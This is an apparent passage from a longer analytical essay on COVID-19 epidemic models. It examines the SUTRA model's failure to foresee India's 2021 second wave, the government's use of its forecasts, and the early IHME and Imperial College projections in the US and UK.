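Agrawal and colleagues prove that for any curve of detected cases, infinitely many curves of total infections satisfy the model's equations, each with its own value of ε. They pick any ε between 0.9 and 1, set c to zero and divide every detected number by ε, and the equations still hold. This is the same scaling argument as for the SIR model, and again the counts determine only q times the population. The range from 0.9 to 1 is enough for the proof, but the actual ambiguity is far wider. For the phase that began in India on 30 March 2021, the estimates are 0.271 for b and 0.0259 for q. All three epidemics below have these values of b and q and the same detected cases every day.

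| Assumed reporting fraction | β | Reach | People infected by the peak in active cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 721 million |
| 1 in 16 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 361 million |
| 1 in 4 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 90 million |

The composites do limit how low ε can be. If the reach can't exceed the whole population, ε must be at least 0.0259, or about one in 39.

The group needs one outside fact to choose among the remaining epidemics that fit the detected cases. They prove that if a modeller knows the total number of infections at the start, only finitely many epidemics fit those cases, and only one fits the first phase. Nobody knows that number, so they adjust the first phase's ε until the model's total matches a blood survey, allowing some days for antibodies to develop. For India they used a survey from December 2020, when infections were low, because uninfected people are less willing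 to give blood during a surge. India had reported about 10 million cases by late December. At one detected case for every 32 infections, that represents 320 million infections, or 23 percent of the population.

Determining the reporting fraction for later phases from one survey requires two further assumptions. The first is that the coefficients change by a constant factor each day while they move from one level to the next. The second is a tie-breaking rule that, where several values of ε fit, selects the one closest to the previous phase's value. The group reports that India's detection rate stayed almost unchanged at one in 32 throughout the pandemic. The tie-breaking rule favours a stable estimate like this but doesn't force one, since the UK's estimate moved from one in 9.3 to one in 2.8.

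The paper gives India's reach after 30 March 2021 as 0.828 ± 0.009. But any error in the survey carries over to this estimate, and a 20 percent error would move it to 0.66 or 0.99.

Other surveys can be used to test the model on numbers it wasn't fitted to, and Agrawal and colleagues report very good agreement with two more from India. The agreement with the earlier one can be checked roughly by hand. India had reported about 2.5 million cases by the middle of August 2020. If one infection in 32 was reported, that implies 80 million infections, and the survey estimated about 74 million. This agreement supports the calibration, but it isn't evidence about whether the composites will keep the same values next month.

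### Phases

The forecast is valid while b and q stay constant, and the group calls each such period a phase. To find a phase, they start with a short stretch of data, lengthen it until R² settles, and then fix the two composites. They keep adding days until the fundamental equation shows significant errors. They take this as the start of a new phase and estimate both composites again. The paper gives no numerical threshold for when R² has settled or when the errors are significant.

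Each phase opens with a drift period, in which the composites move from their old values to new ones, followed by a stable period. The India table has 18 phases that began between 3 March 2020 and 2 June 2022, one every seven weeks on average. Drift periods take up nearly a third of that time. A typical phase therefore had two weeks of drift and five weeks in which a forecast from the composites could work. The forecaster needed some of those five weeks to be sure the drift was over.

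The phase that began on 30 March 2021 drifted for 25 days. Plots in the paper show the data still moving away from a straight line on 21, 23 and 25 April, and lining up only from 27 April. By then India was reporting more than five times as many daily cases as at the end of March. Agrawal and colleagues say the predicted trajectory changed rapidly during the drift and settled afterwards, so they could forecast the peak only about ten days ahead.

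### India's second wave in the coefficient table

The India table makes it possible to work out what the model implied before and during the wave. The figures below take ε as one in 32, c as zero and the population as 1.38 billion. Active cases peak when new cases equal removals, that is, when b × (1 − C/ceiling) equals γ, so

C at the peak = ceiling × (1 − γ/b)

| | Phase from 11 February 2021 | Phase from 30 March 2021 |
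|---|---|---|
| β | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Reach | 0.462 | 0.828 |
| People within reach | 638 million | 1,143 million |
| Ceiling on detected cases | 19.9 million | 35.7 million |
| Detected cases when active cases peak | 14.5 million | 22.5 million |

The February values already implied a second wave, because β had doubled from 0.19, but a modest one. On 30 March India had about 12 million reported cases and half a million active ones. Running the equations from that point gives a peak of about 102,000 new cases a day with the February values and about 368,000 with the March values. IndBiz's *Indian scientists explain limitations of mathematical model to predict trajectory of Covid-19* reports that the group had forecast 100,000 a day before the wave, close to the first figure, and that actual cases were about three times as high. *COVID-19 Pandemic in India* (Babu, Ray and colleagues, 2021) records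 27.7 million reported cases by 28 May, almost 8 million above the ceiling implied by the February values.

The rise in reach accounts for the whole difference, since β fell between the two phases. If reach had stayed at 0.462 while β fell to 0.28, active cases would have peaked when total detected cases reached 12.6 million, about 600,000 more than India had already reported. Instead, reach grew by 505 million people in 25 days, or about 20 million a day.

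The equations don't determine how reach changes, so the modeller has to estimate it from the case curve after the curve has changed. Reach rose from 0.423 in early November to 0.462 in mid-March. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected about 0.47 by late April, when the group's estimate is 0.828. On 10 April, eleven days into the drift, the paper's rule for interpolating the coefficients gives a β of 0.33 and a reach of 0.60. Even a forecaster who had those values, and took them as final, would have put the peak at 17.8 million detected cases, nearly 5 million too low.

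Agrawal and colleagues observe a pattern in the tables that might have served as a warning. After a new variant or an easing of restrictions raises β, reach tends to rise too, but a month or more later. A forecaster who relied on this pattern in March 2021 could have said that India's reach was about to grow, but hardly by how much. In comparable episodes that spring, reach grew by 0.15 in the UK, 0.22 in South Africa and 0.37 in India.

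### What reach measures

In the 2020 model, the group took q to be ε alone. They later included reach because q rose at least a thousandfold in the first couple of months in every region they studied, and no health authority improves its detection that much. Reach explains the rise because an epidemic starts among very few people.

It also changed the estimate of how many Indians had been infected. In November 2020, *Modelling the spread of SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, the journal article on the earlier model, said that India may have reached herd immunity with about 380 million people infected. India had then reported just over 8 million cases, which means about 265 million infections at SUTRA's later rate of one reported case per 32 infections. In SUTRA's account, the first wave ended because the epidemic had run short of susceptible people among the roughly 40 percent of Indians it could reach,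 while the other 60 percent were still susceptible.

Menon, the modeller who had warned against assuming continuity from the past, said in Open's *Indian super model to predict Covid spread lacked clarity* in May 2021 that the main failure was overestimating the share already infected, at over 60 percent. The composites show how easily such a figure can arise. By 11 February 2021 India had reported about 10.9 million cases. Reach was then 0.448, which puts the ceiling at 19.3 million, so detected cases stood at 56 percent of the ceiling. That percentage, which can be calculated from detected cases alone, is the share infected among people within reach. It equals the share of the whole country infected only if reach is 1. With reach at 0.448, the share of all Indians infected was 25 percent.

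Even as a separate coefficient, reach combines several effects. It grows when the virus gets to new people or when immune people lose their protection, and it shrinks when susceptible people get vaccinated. Lost immunity can push it above 1, as it does in India from December 2021 (1.03) and in the US in July 2022 (about 1.3). Changes in immunity also alter the estimated β. Suppose reach is 0.8 and vaccination protects a further 8 percent of the population. The group's rule then multiplies both coefficients by 0.9, so a β of 0.30 falls to 0.27 even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

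Late in the pandemic the estimates of β also became hard to believe. India's value for the phase starting in March 2022 is 3.45, and South Africa's for the same month is 4.35. Over a ten-day infection, these values imply that one person would infect more than 30 others in a fully susceptible population, well above the usual estimates even for Omicron. By then the model counted nearly everyone as immune, so it could fit the continuing infections only with a very high β among the few people still susceptible. If more people could catch the virus again than the model allowed, the true β was lower.

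The group still drew a large conclusion from reach. They compared the growth in reach after Omicron arrived in 32 countries with the share of people who had been vaccinated but never infected, and found a strong correlation. They inferred that Omicron bypassed vaccine immunity almost completely while immunity from infection held up well, and recommended letting the virus spread once a population is vaccinated. But the countries with the most vaccinated and uninfected people, such as Australia and Japan, had kept the virus out with strict controls and were relaxing them around the time Omicron arrived. Opening up to the virus and losing immunity both raise reach, and the two effects can't be distinguished from detected cases. In Australia, reach rose by 97 percent but only 77 percent of people were vaccinated and uninfected, so loss of vaccine protection can't explain the whole rise.

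### Overfitting and the causes of change

Menon counted 24 free values in the model. Rahul Siddharthan, a computational biologist at the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai, objected more generally that the more numbers a modeller can adjust, the greater the danger of overfitting, which means matching the accidents of past data so closely that the match is little help in predicting the future. The count has since grown to about 70, because the 2022 table for India needs a starting date, a drift length and two composites for each of 18 phases.

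Seventy numbers may not seem excessive for more than 900 daily counts, and each phase uses only two composites. The straight line does constrain the model, because a curve that bent the wrong way within a phase would not fit, but the constraint is weak over short periods. Five stable weeks of seven-day averages contain only about five independent values, and a short piece of almost any smooth curve looks straight. When the line does not fit, the method starts a new phase instead of treating the failure as evidence against the equations. A β that varies freely can reproduce practically any infection curve, and SUTRA lets two coefficients vary in steps.

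Menon also criticised the group in Down To Earth's *SUTRA modellers' claim of India reaching herd immunity last September was wrong*, saying the modellers consistently underrated epidemiology and lacked respect for its depth.

Agrawal's answer to such criticism is that a forecaster doesn't need to know why a coefficient has changed. "We just look for what the data tells us," he told The Week, citing the fall in the contact rate during lockdown and its steep rise in March 2021. He is largely right for a forecast of the next few weeks, since the composites are enough whatever produced them. But the cause matters for predicting how long the new value will last, or what will happen when a restriction ends. A β that fell because states closed shops will rise again when the shops reopen, while one that fell because of vaccination may not.

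Agrawal and colleagues name causes for the changes in their account of each country, usually by looking for an event near the date of the change. In South Africa, β more than doubled, from 0.43 to 0.99, in July and August 2021, while restrictions were still in force. They suggest that Omicron was already spreading, although scientists first detected it there in November. An error in the estimated reach could produce the same jump, because so few susceptible people remained in the model by then that a small error in their number would change β a great deal.

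In September 2021, Vidyasagar said one fault of the 2020 model was that it could not be recalibrated over time. Agrawal and colleagues built SUTRA partly to correct this. IndBiz reported that after the second wave, the group said any prediction would need continual readjustment, occasionally every day. Daily readjustment keeps a published curve close to the latest counts, but an official ordering oxygen or hospital beds has to commit to a number several weeks ahead. In April 2021, the ceiling on India's detected cases rose by 16 million in less than four weeks.

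## How India's government used SUTRA forecasts

India's government first planned to combine many models. The Department of Science and Technology said in *DST initiates COVID-19 India National Supermodel for monitoring infection transmission* that two research institutes in Bangalore would contact every COVID-19 modelling project in the country, agree on benchmarks, and test the models as strictly as weather forecasters test theirs. The best would go into one "supermodel" to help policymakers prepare hospitals and choose measures.

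By October 2020 the supermodel was a single compartmental model, the predecessor of SUTRA. Vidyasagar chaired the department's ten-member committee, which also included Agrawal, Kanitkar, Manoj Murhekar of the National Institute of Epidemiology and an official from the office of the government's principal scientific adviser. Agrawal told Deccan Herald that the panel had written to "all the scientists", received 30 proposals and picked two models, which its members then improved together. Menon complained to Down To Earth that the modellers had ignored the plan for a community effort and that the ministry had done nothing about it. India therefore had no national ensemble, the type of forecast that proved most reliable in the American and European hubs.

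The committee had to forecast the epidemic and quantify the effects of lockdown, migration and preventive measures, so the people making the forecasts were also judging the government's handling of the epidemic.

### October 2020: past the peak

The Covid-19 Supermodel Committee presented its results to the press on 18 October 2020. Its *National Supermodel of COVID-19 with Projections* stated, "Pandemic has peaked, but only if sufficient protective measures continue". The committee expected about 10.6 million symptomatic infections in all by February 2021 if people kept up their current precautions, 13.7 million if they reduced them, and 17.6 million if they took none.

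The committee's forecast of 10.6 million total cases by the end of February was good. The model assumed that the authorities detected everyone with symptoms, so its totals are comparable to reported cases. India had reported about 7.5 million cases by the day of the press meeting, so the committee was forecasting about 3.1 million more over four months. India reported about 3.6 million more, for a total of about 11.1 million.

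The model's estimate of immunity was much worse than its case forecast. Vidyasagar called it good news that 30 percent of Indians already had antibodies, according to The Week's *COVID-19 peaked in September, should taper off by February 2021*. A national blood survey around the turn of the year found antibodies in about 20 percent of adults. The committee's own slides contained a warning, since they showed a model estimate of 14 percent for the end of August beside a survey estimate of 7 percent. Officials needed the immunity estimate more than the case forecast to judge whether there would be another wave.

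The condition about precautions was also hard to use. The committee warned that if people relaxed, active infections could rise to 2.6 million within a month. *Lessons from SARS-CoV-2 in India* (Salvatore, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2022) reports that people did become less careful as the country lifted restrictions, yet daily cases fell below 10,000 in February. Anyone watching for the predicted surge could reasonably have concluded that immunity was holding the epidemic down.

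The slides also compared the actual lockdown of March 2020 with alternatives. The committee calculated that more than 2.5 million people would have died by August without a lockdown, against about 100,000 in reality. It estimated 600,000 to a million deaths if the lockdown had been delayed until between 1 April and 1 May. Vidyasagar told the press that the government had been right about both the lockdown and its timing. The committee also concluded that migrant workers' journeys home had made little difference, since infections in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh stayed below projections. It advised against district-level lockdowns and said that all activities could resume with safety protocols.

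Nobody can observe the epidemic that India would have had without a lockdown, so these death figures depend entirely on the model's assumptions. Scientists who spoke to Deccan Herald, most of them anonymously, thought the exercise served to justify what the government had already done. One said the model wasn't designed to test the effect of migration. Agrawal replied, "I can't help if the conclusions support the government policy," and denied any political motive.

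### February and March 2021: no second wave

In late February 2021, India had reported just over 11 million cases. Agrawal said a second wave was unlikely and the total would reach at most 11.3 to 11.5 million by April, according to The Hindu's *Second national wave of infections unlikely, says expert*. He reasoned that about 60 percent of the population had already been exposed. That was three times the national survey's estimate, and it resembles the share infected among only the people the epidemic could then reach.

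Reported cases passed 11.5 million in the third week of March and reached about 12 million by the end of the month. Growth had begun before the forecast appeared or at about the same time. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the reproduction number rose above 1 on 19 February. Agrawal nevertheless tweeted on 9 March that there would be no second wave, as the mathematician Murad Banaji recounts in *Scientific uncertainties, weak institutions, and nationalism led to COVID-19 devastation* (The Caravan, 2021).

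### April and May 2021: the forecasts catch up

On 2 April a senior official coordinating the pandemic response called the SUTRA group to a meeting. The modellers said the wave would peak by the third week of April, most likely at around 100,000 cases a day. India passed 100,000 daily cases two days later. The Tribune reported that the group forecast a peak between 15 and 20 April, with about a million active cases, as in the previous September, and a steep decline by the end of May. Daily new cases instead rose to 200,739 on 15 April and 314,835 on 22 April.

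The group then revised its forecast repeatedly. Rediff's *India to have 38-48 lakh active Covid cases in mid-May* (2021) lists the revisions up to 26 April. Vidyasagar gave the next revision to Reuters, and NDTV published the Reuters report as *India Covid Cases May Peak Next Week, Says Government Advisor* (2021).

| Date of forecast | Peak in new cases | Peak in active cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | by the third week of April, about 100,000 a day | not given |
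| Early April | 15–20 April | about a week later, about 1 million |
| Week before 26 April | not given | 11–15 May, 3.3 to 3.5 million |
| 25 April | 4–8 May, 340,000 to 440,000 a day | 14–18 May, 3.8 to 4.8 million |
| 30 April | 3–5 May | not given |
| Outcome | 7 May, about 414,000 | about 10 May, about 3.7 million |

On 25 April Agrawal gave a range for the first time in this series. He blamed the earlier changes on a slow, continuous drift in the coefficients, which made the right values hard to guess. Menon objected to forecasting a peak within a five-day window, because that ignored the uncertainty in the inputs.

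On 30 April, Vidyasagar gave Reuters a different account of the 2 April meeting, saying the group had told officials that the peak would come between 5 and 10 May. Two days later, he signed a public statement that put the forecast peak in the third week of April. The statement is more believable because it agrees with the forecasts reported in the press at the start of April.

He also said the group had advised officials to concentrate on the next four to six weeks and not to put up structures that would be ready only in July or August, because the wave would be over by then. The advice was sound about timing, but officials planning for those weeks also needed to know how high the wave would go. The peak the group forecast on 2 April was about a quarter of the actual one.

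The group also overestimated how fast cases would fall. In early May, NDTV quoted the group's projection of 20,000 cases a day by the end of June, when India was still reporting about 45,000.

### The statement of 2 May and other explanations

On 2 May 2021, the Department of Science and Technology issued *Scientists working on SUTRA model for charting trajectory of COVID-19*, a statement by the modellers Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar. They gave the 2 April forecast and wrote that it was "clearly" incorrect. They explained that a model can predict with some certainty only while the virus and its transmissibility don't change substantially, and that the virus had been changing very rapidly.

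The statement's first purpose was to deny reports in some media that the SUTRA group had warned in March of a second wave and been ignored. The February forecast and the March tweet support the denial. It does not apply to a separate reported warning. According to Banaji, INSACOG, the government's network of laboratories for sequencing virus samples, reportedly told top officials in early March about the danger of new variants found in India.

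Agrawal has also said that the group went wrong by assuming an upper limit on the contact rate, β, and by calibrating the model to a faulty blood survey. The limit could account for the February forecast, because β doubled that month and the group would not have predicted a wave if it had ruled out such a rise. It explains the April forecast less well, since the doubled β already implies the peak of about 100,000 cases a day that the group gave officials. In April, the group missed the growth in reach.

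The survey is a weaker explanation, because SUTRA's forecasts of reported cases don't depend on it. A bad survey could still have misled the modellers indirectly, by persuading them that few people were left to infect, but the national surveys suggested that many were. Menon, who trusted those surveys, told Down To Earth he was surprised that the group blamed them.

### What other forecasters expected

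Several other forecasters were just as wrong. In ThePrint's *Why India will not see a big second wave of Covid-19*, a columnist used a rough calculation to rule out a significant wave, and later admitted the error. A report covered by The Tribune forecast a peak in the second half of April and about 2.5 million cases in the whole wave. Salvatore and colleagues count 18.7 million cases between 19 February and 15 June.

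Giridhara Babu, an epidemiologist at the Public Health Foundation of India, told The Hindu (2021) on 27 February that only a new variant could give India a second wave worse than the first, and that there was no sign of one yet. But Salvatore and colleagues report that in January and February laboratories found the B.1.617 lineage, which includes Delta, in about 60 percent of 361 sequenced samples from Maharashtra. The sample was small and came from one state, so it could not show how fast the variant would spread nationally. Still, it was evidence that β might be about to change, which fitting to past cases could not provide.

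In Science Chronicle's *India will add four million more COVID-19 cases by May 1* (2021), Babu forecast on 10 April that India would add four million cases by 1 May. It added about six million, so the forecast was a third too low. But eight days earlier, the SUTRA group had forecast a steady 100,000 cases a day, which would have added only about 2.1 million over the same period.

Menon's team predicted that the wave would peak between mid-April and mid-May. In early May he expected the peak in about ten days, give or take two or three weeks. The actual peak fell within both ranges, but they were too wide to be of much use to a hospital manager. Menon told Open that no model could have predicted the wave's intensity, because mutations are random.

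Forecasts of deaths also varied. A team at the Indian Institute of Science projected about 404,000 deaths by 11 June if trends continued, and the official count that day was about 363,000. IHME (2021), the Seattle institute whose early forecasts for the United States had done badly, expected daily deaths in India to peak at 5,600 on 10 May. Official daily deaths peaked more than a week later, at about 4,500. Only the dates are comparable, because IHME's totals were far above the official ones from the start. IHME described the available forecasts for India as "widely divergent".

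Before April, none of these forecasters predicted a peak above 400,000 cases a day. An ensemble of their models would probably have missed it too, but it could have shown officials how much the forecasters disagreed. Babu and colleagues, including Menon, wrote that it would be "audacious" to base public health decisions on a single model.

### Did the forecasts influence decisions?

Officials called the SUTRA forecasts important but not decisive. The modellers wrote on 2 May that they were working closely with the government and that it had always received their input positively. Agrawal and colleagues later said that their predictions had helped policymakers plan health care capacity and decide when to reopen schools. Menon said in May 2021 that outsiders did not know what advice the group had given, or when.

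Critics argue that the forecasts encouraged complacency. Banaji points to the sequence of events. In January V. K. Paul, who chaired the national committee on vaccine strategy, said that the most crowded districts might have herd immunity "to an extent". In February Agrawal claimed herd immunity for the whole country. On 7 March the health minister, Harsh Vardhan, declared that India was in the "endgame" of the pandemic. The government's scientific task force did not meet in February or March, while election rallies went ahead and the authorities backed a full-scale Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage that draws millions.

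Agrawal's tweet can't have prompted the minister's remark, because it came two days later. The committee's October forecast and Agrawal's February claim could have prompted the remark, but so could five months of falling cases. Menon told Open only that the modellers' statements may have created "false optimism" that may have translated into policy.

The government may also have influenced the science. Singh (2021) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Did politics override science during India's lethal Covid wave?*, that senior officials pushed scientists to play down the threat. The Indian Council of Medical Research, the government's medical research agency, published the supermodel study in its journal. Anup Agarwal (not the modeller Manindra Agrawal), a doctor who then worked at the council, said that it fast-tracked the study's approval and that its head reprimanded him for raising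 concerns. In another study in January 2021, researchers warned that a second wave could strike if the government lifted restrictions without other precautions. People familiar with the matter told Singh that the council pressed one of its scientists to remove the council's name from that paper. The council declined to answer detailed questions, and Vijay Chauthaiwale, a member of the ruling party, said that Prime Minister Modi had never told people to lower their guard.

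If Singh's sources are right, officials chose forecasts based on how welcome they were. A better model might then have changed little, because officials could have ignored it or found a more optimistic one.

The forecast of 2 April could have influenced a decision most directly, because the group gave it to a senior official who had asked for it. India's first wave had peaked in September at 97,894 cases a day, so an official who believed that the second would peak at about 100,000 would have expected hospitals to need roughly the same beds and oxygen as they had then. Without a record of the orders that followed, nobody can show that this official, or anyone else, planned on that basis.

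The delay may have led to avoidable cases. Salvatore and colleagues used an extended SIR model to estimate how many reported cases earlier measures would have prevented by 15 June.

| Measure and starting date | Cases prevented (millions) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate restrictions, 19 February | 17.0 | 8.5 to 18.7 |
| Moderate lockdown, 19 March | 17.2 | 13.0 to 18.1 |
| Moderate lockdown, 30 March | 14.9 | 8.8 to 17.5 |
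| Moderate lockdown, 15 April | 3.9 | −8.5 to 12.4 |

These estimates suggest that the government would have gained most by acting in the weeks when Agrawal was saying there would be no second wave. By mid-April, when the forecast peak failed to arrive, even a lockdown might have achieved little. The figures probably overstate the benefit. The team estimated each measure's effect from the fall in the reproduction number in Maharashtra in the spring, or in India in 2020, and growing immunity may have caused part of that fall. The team acknowledges that it can't claim causality.

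A committee of India's parliament concluded in September 2022 that containing the virus in time during the second wave could have saved many lives. This conclusion is about the government's response and does not establish how much the forecasts contributed to the delay.

### The successes the group claims

In the October 2022 version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues list four successful predictions. They say they predicted the timing and height of India's second-wave peak ten days ahead, and the timing of the third-wave peak in India and many of its states. They also say they predicted the timing and height of the Delta peak ten days ahead in the UK and more than a month ahead in the US.

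The second-wave claim is fairly well supported. On 25 April Agrawal forecast that new cases would peak between 4 and 8 May at 340,000 to 440,000 a day, and they peaked on 7 May at about 414,000. Cases had risen by 57 percent in the week to 22 April, so forecasting an end to growth within a fortnight took some skill. The height was easier to forecast, since India reported 352,991 cases on 26 April, already above the bottom of the range. Active cases peaked slightly below the forecast range and at least four days early. By 25 April, though, hospitals were already short of beds and oxygen.

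The paper's section on projections gives no figures for the UK and the US, but the group's tables of coefficients allow a rough check. British cases peaked in mid-July 2021. In the UK table, the coefficients for the phase that began on 15 May stopped drifting in early June, and the phase lasted until 3 August. A forecast made in early July would therefore have used coefficients that stayed stable through the peak, so the claim is plausible.

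The American claim fits the tables less well. US cases peaked in the first half of September 2021, so a forecast made more than a month earlier must have been made by about 12 August. The US table has a new phase starting on 11 August, in which β falls from 0.65 to 0.46 and reach rises from 0.51 to 0.58. Another phase starts on 11 September, with reach at 0.70. Unless the group made the forecast in the first days of the August phase, before the new coefficients had settled, the forecast used values that the group replaced before the peak. It could still have been right, because a lower β and a wider reach push the curve in opposite directions, but by the group's own rule it should have expired in August.

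Whether the SUTRA group predicted India's third wave depends on which forecast is counted. In August 2021 the group expected a wave to peak in October, at under 100,000 cases a day in the best case and nearly 150,000 in the worst, according to South China Morning Post's *The coronavirus model that predicted India's devastating second wave*. Cases fell through October instead. K. VijayRaghavan, the government's principal scientific adviser, had been more cautious in May, telling reporters that a third wave was inevitable but that its timing was unclear, according to DW's *India's third COVID wave 'inevitable,' top scientist warns* (2021).

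The wave arrived with Omicron at the end of December. Early that month, Agrawal had told the news agency PTI to expect a peak of 100,000 to 150,000 cases a day in February. By the middle of January he had revised this to just under 400,000 on 23 January. The peak came on about 20 January, at nearly 350,000. As before, the group got the timing right once the wave was well under way, but its forecasts a month or more ahead put the peak far too low. The group's list of successes includes the third wave but not the August forecast.

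## How the UK and US governments used epidemic projections

Indian officials wanted to know when infections would peak and how high the peak would be. British and American officials more often received projections, which hold only under stated conditions, but many people who used these projections read them as forecasts.

### The first IHME model

On 26 March 2020 IHME, an institute in Seattle, released a model to help hospitals estimate how many beds and ventilators they would need. Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) reports that the model's first national figures projected 2,271 deaths on the peak day, 15 April, and 81,114 deaths in total by August.

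No equation in the model described transmission. IHME fitted an error function to each state's cumulative deaths, D:

D(t) = K/2 × (1 + erf(a × (t − T)))

K is the final death total, T is the day when daily deaths peak, and a sets how sharply they rise and fall. Daily deaths follow a bell curve with standard deviation s = 1/(a × √2). Their growth rate on day t is (T − t)/s².

While daily deaths are still rising, they give very little information about the width, s, of the bell curve fitted to them. Suppose a state has 100 deaths a day, growing at a rate of 0.20 a day. A curve with s = 10 days matches both figures and peaks in 20 days at about 740 deaths a day, with about 18,500 deaths in all. A curve with s = 15 days also matches both, but it peaks in 45 days at about 9,000 deaths a day, with about 340,000 deaths in all.

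IHME took the missing information from places where deaths had already peaked, at first largely Wuhan. Wuhan had locked down, so the projection applied only to places that took similar measures. According to Quartz, the model assumed that every American state would have a stay-at-home order by 2 April.

According to Sudhakar and colleagues, IHME avoided the SEIR equations because its researchers objected that random mixing, with no change in behaviour, implied millions of early deaths, and because they thought deaths were counted more reliably than cases. Both points are reasonable, but a modeller can address the first by lowering the transmission rate β when people cut their contacts.

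IHME's first projection was good up to the peak. Reported US deaths peaked in the third week of April at an average of about 2,200 a day. A single bell curve with the projected peak and total falls to a tenth of its height about a month after the peak, but about 1,500 Americans were still dying each day in mid-May. By 4 August the CDC had recorded about 156,000 deaths, nearly twice the projected total.

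### The model at the White House

Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House coronavirus task force, cited the IHME model at a briefing on 29 March (Schroeder 2021, *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*). Its projections closely matched the government's in-house figures. The same day, President Trump extended the federal distancing guidelines to the end of April, and two days later officials projected 100,000 to 240,000 deaths.

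Washington Free Beacon's *A Popular COVID-19 Model Just Got Rosier* reports that IHME then cut its estimate of US deaths by more than 10,000 in early April, to about 81,000, which was below the White House range. It adds that many state and local leaders were unconvinced by the model, although the federal government had pointed to it as a guide to its decisions. Within days the estimate was about 60,000, which the US passed before the end of April.

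*Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) had by then urged policymakers not to rely on the model, mainly because its projections came from "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis" (quoted in Covid Papers' *Some problems with the model US policymakers are using*). The lack of an epidemiological mechanism mattered most after the peak, when governors needed to know what would happen if they reopened.

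The model's ranges were also far too narrow, as Cripps and Tanner's early checks had found. Sudhakar and colleagues describe one likely reason, which is that IHME calculated the ranges as if the errors in successive cumulative death totals were independent. Each day's total includes the previous day's, so errors carry over. The University of Texas group behind the Austin forecasts corrected this by fitting daily deaths instead.

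Schroeder argues that the death toll of 107,000 by the end of May doesn't prove the model's projection of 60,000 wrong, because the projection assumed full social distancing. The model's web page carried the heading "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Full distancing meant stay-at-home orders, closed schools and non-essential businesses, and severe limits on travel, and much of the country never did this. Schroeder thinks the White House misused the model by citing it to support a short extension of much weaker measures. In his view, the public should have taken 60,000 as a best case, which is far more alarming than the message they heard.

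This reading fits the web page better than it fits what IHME said. Its director, Christopher Murray, told critics, "We were willing to make a forecast", and expressed surprise that most states had not imposed the measures the model assumed. Schroeder acknowledges this, and that the model's documentation uses the word "forecasting".

Schroeder also suggests that, if the model was accurate, the difference of 47,000 deaths resulted from not distancing strictly. That assumption is doubtful, and the difference could equally be the model's error, since a bell curve would have been too low for any state whose deaths fell more slowly than Wuhan's. As evidence, he cites Germany, which acted aggressively and had about 9,000 deaths in its first wave, or about 36,000 for a population the size of America's. Germany's example shows that 60,000 deaths was possible, but not that the model's assumptions were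 right.

IHME used the pure curve fit until 29 April. It then fed revised death estimates into an SEIR model, which let it vary the transmission rate. At the end of May it replaced the bell curve with a flexible one. This third version was the most accurate in a seven-model comparison that IHME researchers took part in. The institute could now also project several policies side by side, which it couldn't do with the first model.

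### Four British projections

British modellers started from the mechanisms of epidemic spread. *Chapter 5*, an official UK government account of pandemic modelling, describes the purpose of the modelling as interpreting data and providing scenarios for different policy options. Four projections became public when the government was deciding on policy, and in each the modellers fitted some coefficients to British data and assumed others.

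| Projection | Assumed, or taken from outside evidence | Fitted to British data |
|---|---|---|
| Report 9, March 2020 | R0, timing of infection, severity, effect of each measure on contacts | early imported infections, set to match deaths up to 14 March |
| 4,000 deaths a day, October 2020 | no further change in policy or behaviour | past transmission rates, from deaths and blood surveys |
| Reopening, July 2021 | vaccine protection, speed at which people would resume contacts | transmission up to early July, from admissions and deaths |
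| Omicron, December 2021 | severity, escape from immunity, booster protection | Omicron's growth relative to Delta's |

The assumed column contains most of what the ministers needed to know.

### Report 9

Imperial College London's Report 9, published by Neil Ferguson and colleagues on 16 March 2020, used CovidSim, an agent-based model that simulates individual people moving between homes, schools and workplaces. Ferguson had built it about fifteen years earlier for influenza. The report compared measures such as closing schools and isolating cases. Under Marschak's maxim, this comparison required knowing each measure's effect on transmission, which could not be estimated from the few hundred cases a day then known in Britain.

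With no measures and no change in behaviour, the report projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the US. Most of the calculation is simple multiplication. The simulation infected 81 percent of people, and Ferguson's team assumed that 0.9 percent of infected people die. In a population of 66 million, that makes about 480,000 deaths, before allowing for the ages of those infected. Halving the fatality rate would have halved the deaths, but varying R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 moved the British figure only from 410,000 to 550,000, because an uncontrolled epidemic infects most people at any of these values.

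The projection that mattered more for policy compared mitigation with suppression. Under mitigation, which slows the epidemic without stopping its growth, demand for intensive care would still reach about eight times capacity and about 250,000 people in Britain would die. Suppression, which pushes the reproduction number below 1, might keep hospitals within capacity.

On the day of publication the government asked people to stop non-essential contact and asked households with symptoms to isolate. Schools closed on 20 March, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a stay-at-home order on 23 March. *Were Lockdowns Justified?* (Van Basshuysen and White, 2021) calls the report instrumental in the change of strategy. The report probably sped up a change that had already begun, since Downing Street officials later testified that they had concluded over the weekend before publication that the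 existing plan would overwhelm the hospitals.

Van Basshuysen and White compared the report's projections with what happened. They chose the scenario closest to actual policy, in which R0 was 2.4 and distancing and school closures began once 300 new COVID-19 patients a week entered intensive care. In that scenario, demand peaked at about 4,000 intensive care beds. England alone had about 3,900 in use at the April peak, and they call the projection "remarkably accurate".

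The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The report contained many scenarios, and another, with R0 at 2.2 and an earlier start, projected a peak of 1,600 beds. Van Basshuysen and White also note that Britain adopted some measures sooner than the model assumed, so a rerun with the actual timing should have projected fewer than 4,000 beds.

The projections matched deaths less well than beds. The most pessimistic version of the strictest strategy had 48,000 deaths over two years, but England alone had about that many by 1 July 2020. A model can match bed use and still underestimate deaths if it projects too many intensive care patients and too few deaths elsewhere. Many of those who died were elderly care home residents who were never put on a ventilator.

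The assumed growth rate was another weak point. Ferguson's team assumed that early infections doubled every five days, but by 23 March the government's advisers estimated that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days. Over three weeks, infections multiply by 18 if they double every five days and by 64 if they double every three and a half. If each infection led to the next after exactly 6.5 days, R0 would be about 2.5 with the five-day doubling time and about 3.6 with the shorter one. The 74 percent fall in contacts that Jarvis and colleagues measured in the first week of lockdown would reduce 3.6 to 0.94, just below 1.

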